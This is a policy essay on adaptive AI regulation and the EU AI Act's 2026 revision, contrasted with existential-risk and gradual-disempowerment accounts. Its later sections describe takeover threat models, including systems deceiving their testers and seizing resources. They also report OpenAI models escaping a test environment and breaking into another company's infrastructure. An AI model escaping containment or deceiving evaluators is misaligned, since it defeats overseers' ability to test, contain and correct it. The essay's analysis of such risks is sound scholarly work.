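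The assumption of independence is also generous, since many countries are influenced by Brussels. Uncertainty about goals has limits too. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the Act and global standards, describes a view of regulation as cooperation, in which rules around the world often serve similar objectives such as health and safety. Countries can agree that medical AI shouldn't injure patients while disagreeing about how much of a doctor's judgment it should replace. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's argument is much stronger on the role of doctors' judgment than on patient safety.

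### Two kinds of certainty

In February 2026, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger turned to the AI Act itself in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. The Commission's proposal was still before the legislators. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind it, and civil society groups that had lobbied for the Act, including European Digital Rights, Access Now and Witness, warned that the proposal could undo hard-won protections. None of this surprised Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, but they were uneasy about "the conviction, on both sides, of the righteousness of their path forward".

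Their reason is that nobody knows how AI will affect human decisions in the long run. They ask whether bias and invented facts, the faults that get most attention, are the most important problems, and what to compare them with, since human advisers have similar faults. They use early steam trains to illustrate the danger of guarding against the wrong risk. According to the essay, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

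The story about oxygen is better known than it is documented, but the history of boilers supports the argument in another way. The United States passed a steamboat inspection law in 1838, after a series of explosions. The law was weak, and explosions continued to harm passengers over the next fourteen years. In 1852 Congress replaced it with a law that required pressure tests and licensed engineers, which worked better. The first law was a mistake worth making only because Congress went back and revised it.

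The authors reject the libertarian advice to hold off until the problems are clear, comparing it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They argue that doing nothing also shapes society, and cite President Trump's executive order against state AI laws as an example. (By the logic of their 2024 essay, the order has another drawback, because it would stop the American states from experimenting.) They call the choice between acting wrongly now and acting too late a fallacy, because it assumes that a society can set rules only once. People can change rules once they know more, which the authors consider "a crucial feature" of regulation.

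They then concede that it seldom works like that. Agreement on a rule is hard to reach, institutions prefer stability, and rules tend to persist even when the evidence has changed. This weakens the answer they have just given, because politics rarely allows a second attempt. It also explains why they ask so much of agencies, which they want to gather evidence through the whole life of a rule and to "learn how to learn", which means examining and improving their own methods of finding things out. After the Überlingen collision, an agency that learned would give the collision-avoidance system priority over the controller, while one that learned how to learn would also ask why the Japanese investigators' warning had taken so long to reach the people who needed it.

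The essay attributes its call for humility and learning to "our recent book" without giving a title. *Guardrails* is the most likely candidate because learning is one of its principles.

### What the Act allows regulators to learn

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not go through the Act's provisions in the essay, and they wrote it five months before the revision became law. They say revising the Act is legitimate in principle, but they do not endorse this revision. Their view of particular articles has to be inferred from their principles.

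The Act is less rigid by those principles than its reputation suggests. Besides the yearly reviews, Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list or remove them without a new law, provided that neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. The Commission can add uses only within areas already on the list, such as employment or education, so addressing a danger in an unforeseen area still requires legislation. The official aims of the Act's sandboxes include "evidence-based regulatory learning". *On the Shoulders of Others* describes sandboxes as a temporary absence or lightening of regulation, but the Act's are stricter because an authority supervises the test throughout.

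The revision shows both what the Act's review process can do and where it fails. After the Act passed, apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures became widespread, a harm the original text had not provided for. Within two years, legislators cited the duty to keep the list of bans under review and added a ban on systems built for this purpose and on those that lack reasonable safeguards against it.

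The postponement is harder to describe as learning. In the preamble, the European Union cites "experience gathered" from the parts of the Act already in force, but that experience concerned late standards and unprepared national authorities. The high-risk duties had not yet applied to anybody, so nobody could have learned whether they protect people or cost too much. In her commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act overregulates, which is the opposite of the civil society groups' complaint.

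The legislators also rejected a more adaptive design. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin a fixed period after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the dates now in force as a backstop. Parliament and the Council kept only the dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and the Commission can't postpone them by failing to confirm readiness. The choice is reasonable, and it shows that adaptability has drawbacks even for legislators who have just revised a law.

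The delay also leaves the Commission with less experience to draw on when it reviews the Act. The revision did not change Article 112, so the report on the whole Act is still due in August 2029. Under the old dates, the Commission would have had three years of experience by then with the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Now it will have twenty months, and only a year for AI in regulated products.

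### What incident reports can and cannot supply

The Act's main source of evidence about harm will be the serious incident reports that Article 73 requires from providers of high-risk systems, normally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, reports will mostly go to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, which must pass them on to the national authority.

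For now this system has almost nothing to work with. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so in practice the duty starts in December 2027. Even then, the many systems already on the market will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not change it could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it uses the system.

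Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office when its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of another company's infrastructure. That is encouraging, but OpenAI also made the episode public, so its report reveals little about what companies would tell the AI Office if they could keep an incident quiet.

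More incident reports would still leave gaps. Ten wrongful refusals among a thousand loan applications would be alarming, while ten among a million might be better than any human loan officer manages. Incident reports give the number of wrongful refusals but not the number of applications. They also do not show how people would have decided without the software, which is the baseline Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger ask about. Such reports are suited to harms that happen at a known time and place, such as boiler explosions. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger worry at least as much that people will slowly lose the habit of judging for themselves, which no provider will report as an incident.

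To learn about such effects, regulators would need to track over years how often people use a system, how often they override it and whether the overrides help. They would also need to compare decisions made with and without the software, as the child protection experiment did. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not require anyone to publish whether intervening improves the result. Sandboxes do not provide this evidence either, because they test products before release, with companies that chose to take part.

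Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that the Act's learning provisions connect many bodies without a clear technical basis for passing information between them at scale. They propose technical sandboxes as that basis. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests adapting the EU's existing open data policies.

The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, modelled regulators who learn about harms only when people use AI. In that case, faster adoption is generally better because harms show up and regulators can react sooner, and the argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. Humility about the future can therefore justify releasing a system and watching what happens, just as it can justify caution. Early release would put the risk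 on the first users.

### Who gets to change the rules

The civil society groups' fear of capture is the most serious objection to rules that are easy to revise. Companies with large legal departments can attend every review, and a foreign government can threaten tariffs at any of them, so political pressure can change a rule as well as evidence. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger acknowledge that regulation is "a political give-and-take", but they make their case for revision while "putting the politics of AI regulation aside". This weakens their case, since politics largely decides when a review takes place and what counts as a lesson. The 2026 revision added a ban and gave the AI Office new powers, so it was not simply the retreat that the groups had feared. But it also established that missing standards are a reason for delay, which gives anyone who wants further delay an interest in late standards.

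Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, observes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private firms pay them more. He warns that if companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know, they can capture the regulator through information alone. Sandboxes give officials direct experience but risk favouring the firms inside them. An agency that must learn continuously needs more expertise than one that enforces a fixed rule, so the proposal for rules that learn makes this problem worse unless the extra staff are funded. The revision says the AI Office must have adequate resources, subject to the budget.

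Frequent change also burdens the people and companies that live under the rules. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, writes that governments are making the rules for AI almost in real time and already changing their minds. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports relief among banks. But a company that prepared on time for August 2026 spent money that its slower competitors could put off, so it has less reason to prepare on time for the next deadline. Rejected borrowers must wait months longer for the new protections. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger treat the preference for stability mainly as an obstacle to learning. They do not say which rules people should be able to rely on regardless of later reviews, although a right is worth less to its holder if it is always provisional.

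Another worry about national variety is that companies will settle wherever the rules are weakest. The Act limits this by applying to systems sold in the EU wherever the provider is based, so a company can escape it only by giving up the EU market. Within the EU, a firm might still look for a lenient national supervisor. The revision makes this less likely by giving the AI Office sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own models, but it also leaves fewer supervisors who might try something different. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University argued in *Foreign Policy* the same year that small companies can't afford to comply with many different laws, so a patchwork may strengthen the largest companies. The authors admit that diversity raises costs, but that admission doesn't address who bears them.

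Finally, the proposal offers few mechanisms. The February essay calls for a "rewiring" of regulatory institutions but does not say which agency should do what, how the work would be funded, or what finding should lead regulators to reconsider a rule. Other work is more specific. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends letting regulators act earlier, allowing experimental rules, and building inspection points for officials into digital systems. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) examines how six countries, from Brazil to Thailand, design sandboxes to speed up learning where AI laws do not yet exist.

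The Commission could use the extra time before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 to publish which results would lead it to tighten, relax or drop each duty, and to start collecting the figures it would need. That would make it harder for lobbyists, or the Commission itself, to decide afterwards what the evidence meant.

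## How the view differs from existential-risk accounts of AI safety

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives urged governments to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Mayer-Schönberger does not seem to have said in public whether he agrees. The German interviews listed on his website page *framers-Interview in der PRESSE* are mostly about *Framers* and *Machtmaschinen*, his 2020 book with Thomas Ramge. The danger *Machtmaschinen* warns of is that a few companies control too much information, and its remedy is to make them share their data. Two later interviews in English, Keen On America's *EPISODE 1862* and Metacast's *Guardrails for the Future of AI with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* (2024), are advertised as covering the regulation of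 companies like OpenAI and the difficulty of making decisions about AI.

Two other texts are weak evidence of his view. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) asks whether people should be afraid of superintelligent machines, but it is a two-sentence teaser that gives no answer and names no expert. The Garamond Agency's publicity for *Framers* lists AI among challenges that "threaten our very existence", but this is loose sales language, since the same list includes populism and unequal wealth.

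Experts at Mayer-Schönberger's and Gasser's universities have been more direct about existential risk. In *No need to wait for the future*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) responded to warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others by arguing that the danger is already here. An interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) rejected that year's call for a six-month pause in AI training as unenforceable and criticized talk of human-level AI as a distraction from misinformation and bias. Mayer-Schönberger may share these opinions, but his position has to be inferred from his publications on other questions.

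### The case for existential risk

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most uncompromising case that AI threatens human survival. Soares summed up the book in acTVism's *Forscher warnt* (2025) as arguing that all life on Earth will end if humanity uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

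The existential-risk argument starts from how companies make AI models. Programmers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the model has acquired. Good scores in training also don't show how it will behave in new circumstances. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners without calories. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to take people's resources and stop them from interfering, even if it did not hate them. In Yudkowsky's words, quoted in the magazine Arc, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

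The last step of the argument is that engineers can only experiment safely on systems too weak to overpower people, but their methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them.

According to Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. If their argument has four steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 66% likely, and reaching 99.5% would take nearly 99.9% confidence in every step. A defender could reply that disaster can come by many routes rather than one chain of steps. Still, lower odds would also justify worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Handelsblatt (2026) that the AI investment bubble has a 75% chance of bursting, because today's capabilities do not earn enough to justify the spending. In the other 25% of cases, he said, the breakthroughs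 arrive and people face systems more powerful than themselves with no way to control them.

### A slow failure and a sudden one

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger describe a different failure in Skeptic's *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?*, which they adapted from *Guardrails* in 2024. Their example is Waymo, whose self-driving system learns best when drivers handle the same situation in different ways, because it can then identify which way is better. If machines made most of the choices, new data would come mainly from machines, and that variety would disappear. They call the result a "decisional monoculture", which cannot adapt when circumstances change. It would also discard inventions that start out worse than what they replace. For example, a machine would have chosen horses over early steam engines because the engines wasted most of their energy.

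The authors think no technical adjustment can easily fix this, since a machine that experiments has to make some choices that look worse. The loss may be smaller than they suggest. Suppose an established treatment works for 70% of patients and a new one for 60%, but doctors could raise the new one to 80% with practice. Software that always picks the treatment with the better record will never use the new one. Software that gives it to 5% of patients lowers the overall success rate by half a percentage point during the trial, and could eventually raise it by ten. Doctors accept similar losses in clinical trials. That still leaves the decision of which unpromising treatment to test, which the authors would want people to make.

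In this account, the software can work exactly as its makers intended. The harm builds up over years as millions of people follow advice that is usually good, and no single decision looks like the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares fear software that does something its makers did not intend, and they blame the companies that build it without knowing how to control it. Because the damage could come too quickly for any agency to respond, they want a worldwide, indefinite ban on research into the most advanced AI. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger would see such a ban as the early, uniform rule they warn about in their work on lock-in. They want many guardrails that leave individuals room to decide, and they want agencies to revise those guardrails.

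### Whether there is only one shot

In their February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reject the idea that "we only have one shot at regulating AI". They are right in the literal sense that a parliament can amend an AI law as often as it likes, and people who fear extinction need not deny this. The essay does not address Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one first encounter with a system able to overpower it, after which there may be no parliament.

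People can learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and find its cause in time to prevent the next one. Exploding steamboat boilers met these conditions. The explosions were obvious, and they left many people alive to demand a better law. The American Congress was therefore able to correct a bad law after fourteen years, though passengers died in the meantime.

A record without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose companies release twenty powerful systems and none causes a catastrophe. Even if each release had carried a 14% risk, the chance of getting through all twenty would have been about 5%. The clean record therefore can't confidently rule out a risk nearly that high. It is even weaker evidence about the twenty-first system if that one is more capable than the others.

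Near misses can fill the gap, as the one over Japan in 2001 could have done for the pilots at Überlingen. Whether they can do so for AI depends on how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If the resemblance is close, society can learn from small accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fails where it matters most, because a system that can deceive its testers may behave well until good behaviour no longer serves its goal. In that case, even an agency that excels at learning would get no warning to learn from.

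The objection limits the essay's argument but does not defeat it. Most of what the EU's AI Act covers, such as credit scoring, hiring and exam marking, produces errors that a society can survive and often correct, so it is sensible to rely on revising the rules there. But if a system's first serious failure could leave no one able to revise them, protection against that failure has to be in place beforehand. The essay partly concedes this when it compares waiting to letting pollution run its course, but it does not explain how to tell which mistakes can be undone.

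The problem also appears in the Skeptic article's own account of what goes wrong, which warns that heavy reliance on machine decisions leads to "an inability to adapt and evolve". A society in that condition would keep the legal power to change its rules but might no longer see a reason to use it. That would be another error people can't learn from, though a slower one, and the assurance that "regulations are human acts that can be changed" does little to address it.

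Their call for humility is more effective against confident predictions of doom. The railway authorities in their essay worried about suffocation and neglected the boilers, and people who focus on extinction could also be worrying about the wrong danger. But wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be worse than overestimating it, because extinction is irreversible, while a government can lift a needless ban, even though the ban may have delayed cures and wealth. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, dispute this asymmetry, arguing that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. That possibility is real, but it supports building such systems only once somebody has a good reason to think they can be controlled.

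### An escape from a test environment

LawAI's article on incident reporting under the AI Act describes a case that both sides can cite. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of another company's infrastructure.

Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares will recognise a small-scale example of their argument, because the models got past a barrier that was supposed to contain them. Stronger models that did the same might reach a target where the damage would be too great for people to recover from.

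The principles in *Guardrails* suggest another reading of the episode. According to LawAI, OpenAI reported it to the regulator, and the company also made it public. Such disclosure lets a society start to learn from a failure it has survived. It was also the technical barrier that failed, which is consistent with Mayer-Schönberger's skepticism of technical solutions.

Even so, the episode is not very reassuring. Regulators should most want mistakes to happen in tests, where they ought to harm nobody, but this test did not stay contained. The incident shows that the survivable errors on which the February essay relies are not automatically safe to produce. However, breaking into part of one company's systems is very far from wiping out humanity, and the incident does not show that more capable models would attempt anything of the kind.

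### Losing control without a takeover

Some accounts of existential risk are much closer to *Guardrails*. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. A state that gets its revenue and soldiers from its citizens has a reason to keep them content. As AI replaces human labour and judgment, that reason weakens, and companies or politicians who keep people involved lose out to competitors who do not.

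Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also fear a gradual surrender that no one decides on. They worry mainly that people will lose abilities such as imagining alternatives and questioning a recommendation, while Kulveit and colleagues worry more that people will lose the power to insist on what they want. The latter concern exposes a weakness in the remedy of empowering individuals, because each decision to delegate may be sensible for the person who makes it. A manager who knows how to override the software and is free to do so will still hesitate if it means losing business to a rival. Mayer-Schönberger made much the same point about privacy when he said that individuals cannot be left to take on Facebook alone.

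David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

So not everyone who fears extinction is a techno-solutionist. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost the opposite. They think no adequate technical fix exists and want a political prohibition, although according to Arc they consider a benevolent superintelligence possible one day. The label better fits researchers who hope that making AI reliably obedient will be enough. Technical work cannot determine whom an obedient system should obey. Guests on the *Framers* panel had raised the same question when they asked who "we" are.

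### Slowing down and preparing

A pause like the one proposed in 2023 would at least give institutions time to study one system before the next arrives. The alternative proposed in the interview published by TUM is to let the technology advance in steps while people develop and adjust the safeguards, which is close to what Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger ask for. Either approach would work for faults that appear within months, but half a year is too short to discover whether doctors or loan officers are losing their judgment.

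Some existing laws require disclosure rather than delay. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has similar requirements. Publication lets outsiders spot a weak plan before an accident exposes it, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

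Winter and Bullock come closest to combining the two outlooks. Like Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, they start from deep uncertainty and fear that an early rule will be hard to undo. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They therefore advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, and call an international ban on frontier AI bad policy and politically unrealistic. But they don't assume a second attempt will go better than the first. Hiring experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, and a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

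They want governments to spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that a measure is worth paying for even if it is 95% likely to achieve nothing, because the other 5% could improve the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The argument is too broad, because it would justify almost any project with a 5% chance of helping, and experts and political attention are scarce even when money is not. It does address resources, which the February essay does not discuss.

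Winter and Bullock's plan still depends on someone recognising when governments should move from preparation to restriction. They would have governments act "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed", but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about deceptive systems, that may not become clear in time. A government could reduce this danger by deciding, before a company has billions of dollars at stake, which test results would stop a training run.
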